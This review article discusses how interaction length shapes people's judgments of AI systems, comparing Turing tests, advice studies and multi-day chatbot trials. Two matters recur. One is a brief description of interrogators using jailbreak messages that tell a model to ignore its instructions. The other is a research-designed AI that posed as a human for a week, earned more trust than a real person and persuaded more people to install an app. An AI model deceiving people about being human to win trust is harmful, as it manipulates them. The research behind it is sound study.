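# How the Length of an Interaction Changes People's Judgments of AI Systems

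## What interaction length is and how it can affect a judgment

*Interaction length* is how much contact a person has had with an AI system before judging it, which could be two minutes of use or two years. It can affect people's judgments of whether a conversation partner is an AI, how far to trust it, and whether it makes mistakes. Most of the systems in experiments on these judgments are *large language models*, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train them further to answer as a chat assistant. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

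In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same underlying model, but the researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, showed emotion and took an interest in the person, while the cold ones stayed formal. Participants rated the model after every chat on a 100-point scale from "boring" to "engaging". The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones after the first chat, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. A researcher who collected ratings only on the first day would have accurately reported that people found the warm chatbot clearly more engaging, and one who collected them only on the last day would have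 accurately reported a slight preference.

Each participant got a version at random, which makes the experiment a *randomised trial*. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the version they used.

### Minutes, turns, sessions and weeks

Researchers measure interaction length in several units, which can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A *turn* is one message from the person and the system's reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation or working period. *Repeated exposure* is contact with the same system over several sessions, usually on different days.

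A conversation in a *Turing test* can last several minutes but contain only a few turns. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game", an *interrogator* exchanges text messages with unseen *witnesses* and tries to tell human from machine. In the three-party version, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at the same time, then picks the one they think is human. The machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine, and random guessing would give 50%. Jones and Bergen (2026) limited each game to five minutes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Some of their machines were given a *persona prompt*, which told them to play an introverted young person who uses slang. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had 8 messages. This count seems to be per chat, because Jones and Bergen describe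 the 22 messages per chat in a later 15-minute version as nearly three times as many. With the two sides alternating, eight messages make four turns, so a typical interrogator had four answers from each witness.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let students discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first of their four experiments, the chats lasted 1.2 minutes on average and contained 6.1 messages, or about three turns. That is about five messages a minute, compared with roughly two in each chat of the Turing test, where the interrogator held two conversations at once and the machines paused before replying. A witness can also affect how many turns fit into a fixed time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot that writes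 long replies leaves the interrogator less time for questions.

The advice experiment measured both trust and reliance. *Trust* is what a person feels or says about a system, and Jones and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire at the end. *Reliance* is acting on the system's advice or output, which they measured by whether the student ended up choosing the answer the assistant had argued for. A person can report little trust and still take the advice, so a finding about one at a given length may not hold for the other.

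A study that lasts days or weeks may include only a few hours of conversation or less. Kirk and colleagues' month-long study involved twenty chats, or roughly 100 to 200 minutes of talk. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people discuss their relationships with a chatbot in five daily sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, at most 100 minutes in all. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish Turing test without a time limit, in which single games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The longest game therefore took as many minutes as the whole five-day trial, although the Finnish players had to judge one partner and answer another on the same screen, so they spent only part of the time judging. Unlike the Finnish game, the five-day trial had overnight breaks, so people could sleep on the advice, try it out on a friend, or forget most of it.

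Short sessions can also add up to a large number of turns. In a two-week study of an emotional-support agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants averaged about four sessions a day with about ten turns in each, for a total of close to 580 turns per person.

Length can also be measured in hours of unattended work for *AI agents*, which are models that carry out a task in many steps on their own, for example by writing and running programs. A person may type one instruction and read the result six hours later, having taken only one turn. The hours an agent works unattended affect what can go wrong in the task, but they are a poor measure of how much of the work the person has seen.

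Two more studies fill in the ends of the range. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a machine. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, asked volunteers to text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one of the two was a language model. Side by side, the lengths look like this:

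| Study | What people did | Length | Who decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | Guessed whether one partner was human | 2 minutes per game | Researchers |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Took advice on reasoning questions | Mean of 1.2 minutes and 6.1 messages per chat; five chats | Participant, within 5 minutes |
| Jones and Bergen, short version | Picked the human of two witnesses | Median of 4.2 minutes and 8 messages | Interrogator, within 5 minutes |
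| Jones and Bergen, long version | The same | 15 minutes; median of 22 messages per chat | Researchers |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Picked the human of two witnesses | Mean of 14 minutes | Interrogator |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | Judged a partner while answering another | 30 to 100 minutes | Players, after a required minimum |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Sought relationship advice | Five daily sessions of 15–20 minutes | Researchers |
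| Gressel and colleagues | Texted with two partners | Seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each | Researchers set the minimum |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked about personal or political topics | Four weeks of 5–10 minute weekday chats | Researchers |

### How a fixed length drops out of the conclusion

If every participant in a study gets two minutes, the study cannot show how that time limit affected their judgments, however large the sample. Jannai and colleagues had over a million players, but no ten-minute games to compare with the others. Yet people usually repeat the results of such studies as facts about the system, such as that a model passes for human or that people trust an assistant. The title of Jones and Bergen's paper states that large language models pass the Turing test. The abstract adds that they imitate people effectively "in short interactions", a qualifier that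 is easy to lose when someone repeats the title.

Researchers disagree about whether the usual five-minute limit comes from Turing. Jones and Bergen describe five minutes as the length that Turing suggested. Temtsin and colleagues read Turing's passage as a prediction of how well interrogators would do after five minutes, and say he never set a time limit for the game. They think a limit puts interrogators under time pressure and may push them towards simpler questions, so the convention could be affecting the results.

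In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, which makes it impossible to tell whether their effects last. Jones and colleagues raise a similar problem with experiments on persuasion, where participants often meet the AI for the first time. They explain that researchers can't simply correct for this, because the direction of the error is unknown until someone varies the length of the interaction. Short experiments underestimate a system's influence if people come to trust it as they use it, and overestimate its influence if people learn to spot that it is unreliable.

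A little algebra shows what goes missing. Let $R$ be a person's rating, let $T$ be 1 for a warm chatbot and 0 for a cold one, and let $L$ be the number of sessions so far. Suppose that

$$R = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 L + b_3 (T \times L)$$

plus some individual variation. The term $b_2$ is the change that length brings to everybody's ratings. The term $b_3$ is the extra change for people with the warm version. The gap between the two groups is then $b_1 + b_3 L$. In a study with only one length, $L$ never varies, and no analysis can separate $b_1$ from $b_3$. The researcher sees their combined value at that one length and reports it as the effect of warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial the gap went from 11 points at session 1 to 4 points at session 20, so if the change was steady, $b_3$ was a little over a third of a point per session, downwards. Akbulut and colleagues fitted a model of this general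 form to the ratings that they collected each day.

When $b_3$ differs from zero, length is a *moderator*, meaning it changes the size of another effect. Detecting a moderator requires the product term. Temtsin and colleagues tested whether longer games led to more correct identifications, but their equation included game type and duration without their product. Their test can therefore show whether length mattered across all the games together, but not whether it helped interrogators more against a machine than in the comparison game, where a man posed as a woman.

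Length can also be *confounded*, meaning that it varies together with something else and either could have produced the result. Jones and Bergen ran their 15-minute version to see whether machines would still pass in games three times as long. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, one of the two main models in the five-minute games, and GPT-5 replaced it. Both length and model differ between the GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 games, and Temtsin and colleagues rightly say that the data cannot be used to separate their effects. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other main model, is a better comparison because it took part in both versions with the same kind of persona prompt. The comparison is still imperfect because interrogators could end the short games early but had to play the long ones to the end.

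*Self-chosen length*, which the participant decides, may be a result of the judgment as well as a cause. An interrogator who spots the machine in the second reply has no reason to continue, while one who can't decide between the witnesses keeps asking questions. Short games will then look more accurate than long ones, even if every extra minute helped. Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators, who could take as long as they liked, averaged 14 minutes when one witness was a machine and 24 minutes when one was a man posing as a woman. The researchers suspect that the second task was harder, or possibly more absorbing. Either explanation would mean that the interrogator's experience of the game affected its length, so a correlation between duration and accuracy in such data should be interpreted cautiously.

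Kirk and colleagues compare interaction lengths in two ways, one sound and one weaker. In their month-long trial, they randomly assigned people to a warm or a cold chatbot, so the difference between those groups is trustworthy at both session 1 and session 20. They also ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had one session and then no contact for a month, which helps separate the effect of a month passing from the effect of a month of conversation. But they did not randomly assign people to have one session or twenty. The people in the two trials came from the same recruitment pool but may still have differed, so Kirk and colleagues label comparisons between the trials as non-causal.

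### Four routes from length to judgment

Judgments can vary with interaction length for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

The simplest way length can affect a judgment is by giving people more evidence, even when the system's quality stays the same. Suppose a system makes visible slips at random in 2% of its replies. The chance of seeing at least one slip in $n$ turns is $1 - 0.98^n$. That is 8% after four turns, as in a five-minute Turing test, 20% after eleven turns, as in a fifteen-minute test, and 98% after 200 turns.

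People have to be able to see a slip for it to affect their judgment, though. They mostly ask an AI about things they do not already know, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Jones and colleagues therefore varied whether people received *ground-truth feedback*, which told them the correct answer after each decision. The study measured *trust calibration*, the match between how much a person relies on a system and how accurate it is, and found that reliance moved towards accuracy only with the feedback. A longer conversation gives a person more evidence about how a system talks but may give them none about whether it is right.

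A longer interaction can also change the person judging, even if the system stays the same. De Jong expects that professionals who are repeatedly prompted to stop and reflect before accepting an AI's suggestion may learn to click through the prompts, as people do with security warnings. People can also grow attached to a chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues asked their participants every week how sad they were that the conversations had ended. People can also tire of a system, or become more skilled at using or questioning it. Temtsin and colleagues gave their interrogators a practice round with a dummy chatbot so that less of this learning would happen during the real game.

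A third possibility is that the system itself behaves differently later in an interaction. A language model's *context window* is the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. The model's two-hundredth reply is therefore based on a much longer input than its first, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The added text can change the model's replies, and the model may also miss details in it. When the window is full, the software around the model has to drop or condense the oldest material.

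Developers can also carry material over from one session to the next. Gressel and colleagues' texting partner began each day with its invented life story, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages, so it had far more information about its correspondent on the seventh day than on the first. Jones and colleagues kept all five advice chats in one context window, so the assistant could refer back to them. Carrying material over may improve a system or make it worse. A *late failure* is an error that becomes likely only after many turns or sessions, unlike the random slip in the arithmetic above, which is as likely in the first reply as in the last. A thousand people with four turns each will see plenty of random slips between them but may never see a late failure.

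An observer may be unable to tell whether a system has changed or the person judging it has. *PAIR* (2026) reports that people who used a conversational agent for two weeks wrote less per turn as the days went by and rated the agent as slightly more helpful. Nine of them described adapting their wording or approach to the agent. One woman could not tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. Another participant, however, wrote shorter messages because the advice had become repetitive.

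An experimenter can do better than users by controlling the chatbot's memory. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group a chatbot that received summaries of earlier sessions and another group a chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. Over five days, ratings of competence and closeness rose about as fast in the group without memory as in the other group, and memory cannot have caused the rise in the group without it. This suggests that the people changed, or possibly that the topics affected the ratings, since each day had a different topic. Kirk and colleagues likewise randomly assigned which participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

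Finally, the people who remain may differ from those who began. *Attrition*, the loss of participants or users over time, can shift an average without anyone changing their mind. If 60 users of a chatbot rate it at 80 and 40 rate it at 30, the average is 60. If 30 of the dissatisfied users then leave, the average among the remaining 70 is about 73.

Paid experiments often lose few participants. In Kirk and colleagues' month of chats, 91% of the people who started took part in the last one. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% between the first session and the fifth, at similar rates in each group. Dropout was higher among Gressel and colleagues' volunteers, who were not paid by the hour. Of the 32, 10 withdrew during the study for lack of time or interest. None left because of harm, but losing interest in two texting partners is likely related to what a person thinks of them.

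Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who had completed all five sessions. Because the group stayed the same, the rise in their ratings cannot come from unhappy participants dropping out. But the rise was measured only among people who were willing to come back four times, for $20 an hour and a bonus at the end. Users of a commercial chatbot are not paid to return, and those still using it after a thousand sessions could have stopped after any earlier one.

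## Telling an AI from a person in conversations of two to forty-five minutes

In a Turing test that lasts minutes, people have little time to drop out, grow attached or change their habits, so length should matter mostly because it gives the interrogator more evidence. How much this helps depends on whether each new answer adds anything to the earlier ones and whether the interrogator interprets them correctly.

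### How evidence adds up over a conversation

Suppose that each exchange (one question and the witness's answer) gives the interrogator one cue, such as a typo, a joke or an oddly complete reply, and that higher scores mean more human-seeming cues. Let $d$ be the average gap between humans and machines on this score, in standard deviations.

Cues from the same witness also tend to be similar. Someone who writes stiffly in one message will probably write stiffly in the next, so the second stiff message adds little new information. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two cues from one witness, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

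After $n$ exchanges the interrogator adds up the cues. The gap between the average human total and the average machine total is $nd$, and the standard deviation of a total is $\sqrt{n(1+(n-1)r)}$. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the strength of the evidence:

$$D_n = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

In a three-party game the interrogator compares two totals, and the difference between them varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as either one alone. The chance of picking the human is therefore

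$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{D_n}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

With a weak cue ($d = 0.25$), the interrogator is right 57% of the time after one exchange. If the cues are unrelated ($r = 0$), accuracy rises to about 69% after 8 exchanges and 81% after 24. If they are modestly correlated ($r = 0.2$), it rises to about 63% after 8 exchanges but only 64% after 24. At that correlation, accuracy would not exceed about 65% however long the conversation lasted, because $D_n$ can never exceed $d/\sqrt{r}$.

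Cues can also mislead. If interrogators take slang as a sign of a human, and the machine uses more slang than the real person, $d$ is negative for that cue. With $d = -0.25$ and unrelated cues, accuracy falls from 31% after 8 exchanges to 19% after 24.

A real conversation mixes good cues with bad ones, and $d$ can change as it goes on. A persona may become less convincing after ten minutes, or the interrogator may think of a better question. People also forget things and lose focus, which the formula doesn't account for. Even so, it shows that more time improves detection only if the later exchanges bring cues that are both new and truthful.

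### Five-minute and fifteen-minute games

The best-known comparison of two lengths comes from Jones and Bergen. Their 1,023 five-minute games involved 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, and got no feedback on their verdicts. The machines included GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and rearranges what the person typed. ELIZA served as a check, because if interrogators could not spot even ELIZA, their failure to spot a language model would mean little.

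With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73%, so interrogators picked the real human in only 27% of those games. In the formula, that accuracy corresponds to an evidence strength of about −0.87. Something in the conversations misled the interrogators, since a lack of time alone would have left them guessing, with an accuracy of 50%.

Jones and Bergen then recruited 205 more people on Prolific for 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 with the persona prompt had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. They count a machine as passing if interrogators do not pick the human significantly more often than chance. Both language models passed again by that standard. The table below shows the win rates by group, with a dash for combinations they did not test.

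| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45.4% | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 16.8% |

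The drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to longer games alone, because the model changed from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and only the 73% includes undergraduates. LLaMa-3.1's overall figure was 56% at both lengths, but this doesn't show that length had no effect, because the undergraduates, who were harder to fool, lowered the five-minute average.

The closest like-for-like comparison uses only LLaMa-3.1's games with Prolific participants. It won 90 of 139 five-minute games (64.7%) and 84 of 151 fifteen-minute games (55.6%), a drop of 9.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a drop of 20, and it is a little too narrow because it treats every game as independent when the same people played several. ELIZA's win rate on Prolific fell by a similar amount, from 27.4% to 16.8%, and the interval for that drop also includes zero. The two drops together are somewhat more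 persuasive than either alone. Pooling them gives a drop of about 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18 that also assumes the games are independent.

There is some sign that the longer games helped interrogators, but Jones and Bergen did not randomise length. They ran the longer games later with new recruits, and each interrogator judged two games instead of four. The number of games could matter because accuracy in the five-minute Prolific study varied with how many games a person had already completed. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, read those results as showing that detection got worse with repetition. If they are right, playing fewer games would have raised average accuracy even without the extra minutes.

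If length accounted for the whole nine-point difference, the longer game raised interrogators' accuracy from 35% to 44%, or from being misled to nearly guessing. The fifteen-minute data put their accuracy against LLaMa-3.1 somewhere between 36% and 52%, so even without comparing the two studies, we can conclude that the extra ten minutes did not make these people good at spotting the machine. Temtsin and colleagues stress that the machines passed by a narrower margin in the longer games, and ask whether a still longer game would reverse the result. It might, but a single uncertain difference between two lengths cannot show whether the margin would keep shrinking or level off, as it would if the cues were correlated.

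Jones and Bergen also tested whether duration affected accuracy in the five-minute study, where some interrogators stopped early. Overall, interrogators were slightly more accurate in longer games, but the p-value was .17, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear about 17% of the time if none existed. They were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa-3.1 (p = .01) and less accurate in longer games against ELIZA (p = .04). The ELIZA result is what we would expect if interrogators who quickly recognized the machine ended their games early. Interrogators' choice of when to stop could also have affected the LLaMa-3.1 result. In the fifteen-minute study, where no one could stop early, accuracy had no detectable relationship with the number of messages for any of the machines (all p > .5).

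UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, refers to "extended five or 15-minute conversations", but every win rate it reports comes from the five-minute games, not the fifteen-minute replication.

### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues' untimed games produced almost the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly told GPT-4-Turbo from a human witness. The median game lasted 12 minutes, slightly under the mean of 14. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the interrogators' score with that of the man-and-woman comparison game. The abstract and the statistical tables agree that the 36 belongs to the computer game, and that interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games in the other.)

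Duration did not predict accuracy in the experiment (p = .17). Only four of the games ended within five minutes, and all four ended in a correct verdict. Temtsin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that shorter time limits may explain why machines passed in earlier studies. Rahimov and colleagues go further and cite the experiment as evidence that longer conversations improve detection.

This null result is weak evidence against an effect of length. Because length was self-chosen, harder games may have run longer, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. Only one person made a mistake in the computer games, so nearly all the errors in the analysis came from the man-and-woman game, which involves a different judgment. A sample of 74 games is also too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. The estimated coefficient was positive, at 0.001 per second after rounding. If that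 estimate is right, ten more minutes would multiply the odds of a correct answer by roughly 1.8, but the study could not distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

Length is also only one of several differences from Jones and Bergen's games. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and newer models had long overtaken it by the paper's August 2026 version. The prompts also differed. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, whereas Temtsin and colleagues told their model to be a Canterbury student who answers "in formal language for up to two sentences", seldom asks a question back, and often makes grammatical errors. Formality is risky because people often take it as a sign of a machine.

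The setting probably helped the interrogators too. They sat in a laboratory and played once, after a practice round. They came from the same university community as the human witnesses, so they could ask about things that both would know. Jones and Bergen suspect that this shared knowledge is why their undergraduates did better than their Prolific participants.

Jones and Bergen's games in which undergraduates faced GPT-4o with the minimal prompt give a rough idea of how much these differences could account for. The players were students, and the model was an OpenAI model of the same general family as GPT-4-Turbo, with no slang-using persona. They picked the human in 83% of games, within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators reached 97% against GPT-4-Turbo, with an interval from 88% to 100%. So most of the gap between 27% correct against GPT-4.5 and this 97% appears without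 any change in the time limit. The remaining fourteen points could come from the extra minutes, but also from the prompt or the laboratory.

The untimed games are more useful for estimating how much time people want. Temtsin and colleagues advise researchers who include the man-and-woman version to allow at least 44 minutes per game, which is that version's average duration plus two standard deviations. For the computer game alone, 23 minutes would have covered 90% of their trials. A five-minute limit cuts off most interrogators before they would have stopped on their own, though it is unclear how many verdicts this changes.

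### Other live tests and the case for longer ones

Tests of different lengths can involve similar numbers of messages. In the two-minute game "Human or Not?", each player sent four or five messages on average, according to Rahimov and colleagues, about as many as an interrogator sent to each witness in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Players were right 73% of the time when their partner was human, according to Jannai and colleagues, and 60% of the time when it was a machine, according to Temtsin and colleagues. Some human players imitated chatbots for fun, which would lower the 73% for reasons unrelated to time. Players also had only one partner per game, so they had to compare the machine with their idea of a person instead of a real one.

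Temtsin et al. and Rahimov et al. both discuss a seven-minute test by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 games. This result suggests that detection is easy, but ten games are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Temtsin et al. also note that the paper gives no reason for choosing seven minutes. The test therefore adds little evidence about how conversation length affects detection.

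The argument for longer tests predates these models. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) judged five minutes too short and proposed 30 minutes, or an open test that continues until each player is certain. Walsh was writing about chatbots such as Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and changed the subject when a question was too hard. More time helps against a program like that because the interrogator can return to the question it avoided. A language model can usually answer the question, so extra time may reveal less about it.

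Rahimov and colleagues tried to show that a more demanding test changes the result. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the "simple" test, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always the machine. In the "enhanced" test, they had five minutes with a machine and a human side by side. When the model had instructions to act human, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it as a machine in the simple test, and 22 of 31 (71%) did in the enhanced test. Without those instructions, accuracy was 68% in the simple test and 93% in the enhanced test.

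Length may have contributed very little to these large differences, so the experiment is better evidence for improving a test's design than for making it longer. The enhanced test also added a human for comparison, a quiz to screen out inattentive participants, and a bonus that doubled the pay for a correct answer. Someone who guesses between the enhanced test's two witnesses is right half the time, while someone in the simple test who tends to believe strangers are human is nearly always wrong.

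### When the experimenter sets the length

The best way to isolate the effect of length is to show people more or less of the same kind of conversation. Several research groups have done this with transcripts and mostly found that length made little difference.

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, collected conversations between two humans, a human and a machine, or two machines. They cut each one to eight lengths, from the first 3 messages to all 24, and 250 people judged whether each speaker was human. The machines were models of that period, including GPT-3 and Meta's chatbot Blenderbot. Across more than 7,700 judgments, people correctly identified humans 66% of the time and machines 47%. Judges were only very slightly more accurate with longer excerpts. Accuracy improved most clearly in conversations where one of the weaker GPT-3 models talked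 to itself, which suggests that longer excerpts help judges when a model's messages get worse as the conversation goes on.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) predicted in advance that people would judge longer discussions more accurately. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a language model, with the same number of comments in each. People picked the real one 61% of the time, and length had no significant effect (p = .36). When the researchers analyzed each length separately, accuracy peaked at 8 comments and was close to chance at 16. Only the 8-comment result differed significantly from the single-comment result, so the peak may be noise. If it is real, readers may have lost focus in the long threads, an effect that the accumulation formula leaves out. A study of spoken conversations, *Human or Machine?*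 (2026), also found no significant trend in accuracy as dialogues got longer.

A longer transcript gives a reader more of whatever the speakers happened to discuss, while a judge in a live conversation can use an extra minute to follow up a suspicious answer. That ability might matter a lot. In a small live test by Zhang and colleagues, a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time, and all ten verdicts were correct after an average of only 2.5 exchanges.

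In one of those games, the judge asked both witnesses to name a project they had done with AI. The machine replied politely that it hadn't worked on one specifically, while the human typed "Object recognition". The human witnesses were using phones, so differences in typing speed and message length may also have helped the judges. The test was tiny, and in three of the ten conversations the human was pretending to be a machine. Still, its judges did much better than the readers, with far less text.

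### Evidence that interrogators do not use

Five minutes of conversation may contain enough evidence to tell an AI from a person, and people may fail to use it. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse Turing Bench* by giving software the paired transcripts from 557 of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asking which transcript had the human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text from its statistical patterns, was right in 89%.

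GPTZero did well on short and long dialogues alike, while people stayed near chance at most lengths. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy for any of the judges, though they warn that there were few very long dialogues and that the mix of machines varied with length. The persona prompt made a much bigger difference, cutting human accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, but leaving GPTZero's about the same. The judging models were newer than the ones they judged and may have seen similar output in training, so their scores may not carry over to newer witnesses. Even so, the transcripts clearly contained information that separated most of the machines from the humans. Another ten minutes of similar conversation may not help a person who doesn't notice that information.

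One reason people miss it may be that their idea of how a machine writes is out of date. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each participant made a single judgment. A simple statistical model could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typos. People did far worse. Their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. (These values are not directly comparable with $D_n$ above, because Zhao and colleagues leave out the usual division by $\sqrt{2}$ for a choice between two items.)

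People still treated a long answer as a sign of AI. This had worked for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer than human ones. The fall in sensitivity is also evidence against Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their GPT-4-Turbo result may generalise to other language models because progress has become incremental.

Participants who frequently used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers and gave more weight to punctuation and typos. This hints that months of ordinary use could teach people something that a few more minutes in a test would not. But frequent chatbot users had no consistent advantage in Jones and Bergen's games. The two results may be consistent, because a developer can remove the cues that experienced users have learned by prompting the model to write casually and make mistakes.

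### Which questions expose a machine

Most interrogators do not ask very revealing questions. Jones and Bergen classified what people did in the five-minute games and found small talk, such as questions about the witness's day or job, in 61% of them. In half the games, interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning.

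Some of the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or made bizarre remarks, and others used *jailbreaks*, messages designed to make a model abandon its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that training text is full of descriptions of what it feels like to be in love or to have the wind on one's face, so a model has plenty to imitate. Nonsense messages have fewer precedents, so a human's reaction to one is probably harder to copy.

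Better questions raise $d$, while longer conversations raise $n$. With correlated cues ($r = 0.2$), an interrogator whose questions have $d = 0.25$ cannot exceed about 65% accuracy, however long the conversation lasts. One whose questions are twice as revealing ($d = 0.5$) reaches 71% after only four exchanges. Changing the type of question may also lower $r$, because a witness's reaction to nonsense provides information that a fifth answer about hobbies does not.

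However, participants chose these strategies themselves, so it is unclear how much the questions helped. People who think of trying a jailbreak may already be better at spotting machines. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific participants, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other strategy, which suggests that their choice of questions does not explain their whole advantage. Rahimov and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 83% accuracy on less common topics such as humour and logic and 73% on the weather, but each of the less common topics came up in only one or two conversations.

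Interrogators most often justified their verdicts by the witness's writing style (27%) or by how the conversation flowed (23%), and some cited only a gut feeling. They were most accurate when they focused on how directly a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know. A gap in knowledge is now a fairly good sign of a human, since a model has to imitate one. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people told machines from humans with 72% accuracy, a more basic clue was that the machines wrote much longer messages than the people did.

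Jones and Bergen propose testing whether people can learn the more successful strategies, and whether practice with feedback would help. Either might improve accuracy more than another ten minutes of conversation would. But few people would use a strategy such as opening with nonsense or a jailbreak unless they already suspected a machine, and the volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' week-long texting study had no warning that they might be texting with one.

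## Telling an AI from a person over days, without a warning

In a Turing test, the interrogator knows to look for a machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier paper on their five-minute games, notes that interrogators in the three-party format also know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine, and can compare it with a real person. Someone texting a new acquaintance usually has none of these advantages. They can't work out that the acquaintance is an AI until it occurs to them that it might be.

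### Noticing, suspecting and concluding

Someone who hasn't been warned that they might be talking to an AI has to go through three steps to identify one. First, they notice something odd, such as a reply that ignores their question. Next, they suspect an AI rather than putting the oddity down to tiredness or a bad memory. Finally, they conclude that it is an AI. A longer acquaintance gives them more oddities to notice, but also more time to find innocent explanations and more reason to worry about giving offence.

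*Bayes' rule* shows how much the missing warning matters. If $E$ is everything the person has seen so far, then

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid E)}{P(\text{human} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{AI})}{P(E \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

Suppose an AI is ten times as likely as a human to write the messages a person has received. Someone who starts at even odds should now be 91% sure that the sender is an AI. Someone who starts at 1% should only be at 9%, and could reasonably carry on chatting. If the idea has never crossed a person's mind, their starting probability is in effect zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it until something else makes them consider the possibility.

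### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long study in which each volunteer texted two partners, one a person and the other an AI. They told volunteers that both partners were people and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Most volunteers came through one university, and the analysis covers the 22 of 32 who finished the week, texting each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The rules banned calls, voice notes and photos, so volunteers couldn't use the easiest ways to check whether a partner was human. Both partners tried to win the volunteer's trust, and on the last day both asked them to install a harmless app.

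After the chats, but before they learned about the AI, participants filled in the same trust questionnaires for each partner. The items included whether they could confide in the partner and whether the chats had made them feel less lonely. The AI scored higher overall (p = .007), on emotional trust (p = .004) and on felt connection (p = .020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = .076) and on a scale of trust in online settings (p = .085), but chance could more easily explain those two differences.

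The AI also got more people to install its app, ten of the 22 participants (46%) against four (18%) for the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact paired test gives p = .03. With any less overlap, p is at least .07. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext.

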